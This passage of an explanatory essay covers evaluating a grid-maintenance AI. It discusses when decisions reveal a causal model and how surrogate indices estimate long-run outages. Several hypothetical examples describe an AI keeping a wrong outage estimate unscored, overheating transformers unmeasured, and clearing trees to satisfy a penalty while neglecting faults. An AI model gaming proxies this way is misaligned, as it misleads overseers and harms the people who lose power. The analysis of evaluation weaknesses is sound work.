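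If the agent makes the best decision under every mixture, its decisions reveal, in almost all environments, the complete causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model includes the probabilities of variables the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, they reveal an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof works by finding the points where the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose sending a crew to a transformer costs 1 and ignoring a faulty transformer costs 10, so the best policy is to send a crew when the chance of a fault is above 10%. To find the natural fault rate, p, an experimenter creates a fault with probability m and otherwise leaves the transformer alone, so the total chance of a fault is m + (1 − m)p. If the agent starts sending crews when m reaches 8.2%, p must be 2%.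 The experimenter can find the rest of the model by mixing shifts to other variables.

The theorem gives no guarantee about variables that do not influence the agent's utility. A maintenance AI whose utility depends only on money saved could make perfect decisions under every shift while being completely wrong about how many homes lose power. Adding an outcome penalty to its objective makes its utility depend on the actual outages, but not on those in the reference world. The penalty uses the estimate Q̂ in their place, so an agent could have the wrong Q̂ without losing any utility unless someone scores Q̂ on held-out occasions.

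There are also rare exceptions among the variables that do influence utility. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. An agent that maximizes average utility has no reason to respond to this variable, so we can't learn about the variable from the agent's decisions. A KL penalty depends on the whole distribution, including the spread that such an agent can ignore.

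The result also requires the agent to cope with shifts to every variable in the environment, far more than any operator could test. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment, whereas maintenance changes the grid. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. They stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, so good results in ordinary weeks do not show that the AI has one.

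### Short trials and long-run outcomes

Waiting two years to see how the planners' schedule turns out may be impractical, even if the operator can run it for ten weeks. Researchers in medicine and business often use a surrogate, a short-run measurement that predicts the outcome they care about. Susan Athey and co-authors combine several of these into a surrogate index:

1. In older records, fit a model μ(S, X) that predicts the long-run outcome Y from short-run measurements S and background facts X.
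2. Run a short randomized trial and record S for each unit.
3. Average the model's predictions over the units that received each action a, which gives E[Y(a)] = E[μ(S, X) | A = a].

Suppose the older records show that 30% of districts with overgrown lines have a severe outage within two years, compared with 10% of districts with clear lines. At the end of a ten-week trial, 20% of the planners' districts and 40% of the AI's have overgrown lines. The index predicts a severe outage in 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14% of the planners' districts, and in 18% of the AI's.

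*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this method. The trial must be free of confounding, which randomization ensures. The link between S, X and Y must be the same in the trial as in the older records. Finally, once S and X are known, knowing the action must not help predict Y any further. This condition, called surrogacy, requires the action's whole long-run effect to pass through the short-run measurements.

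Surrogacy fails if the AI also runs transformers hotter and nobody measures their temperature. If the heat adds six percentage points to the two-year risk, the true risk in the AI's districts is 24% instead of 18%.

The planners' 14% is less exposed to this problem, because the older records come from the planners' own schedule and already include its effects on things nobody measured. But the link between early measurements and later outages still has to be the same as it was in those records. If the AI ran the grid before the trial, the planners' districts start with transformers that the AI has already overheated. If that damage adds three percentage points, the right stepwise baseline is 17%, and nothing in the older records would show the difference.

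Hidden causes can break surrogacy even when the whole effect passes through the measurements. Overgrown districts may often be remote, and remote districts may have more outages for other reasons. Estimates based on the records would then overstate how much clearing trees helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden confounding leads to overestimates of long-run effects. It also describes the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases users' short-term engagement on average but makes fewer of them stay in the long run.

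Companies often use much simpler surrogates. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes using the short-run effect on a metric as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric, sometimes after multiplying it by a conversion factor. The short-run effect can be measured over as few as seven days.

The only direct way to test a surrogate index is to wait for the long-run outcome and compare. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with 18 months of revenue. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy chosen to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, so the choice of surrogate mattered. This is good evidence for an index in one business, where early and late outcomes were closely related.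 To test an index for the planners' schedule in the same way, the grid operator would have to keep some districts on that schedule for the full two years.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome once people act on it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, if a long trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will rush to sell products that lower it, changing the distribution of cholesterol levels in the population. Likewise, an AI whose penalty depends on tree clearance has a reason to clear trees and neglect faults that the index leaves out. A line clear of trees would then no longer predict as few outages as it did in the planners' records.
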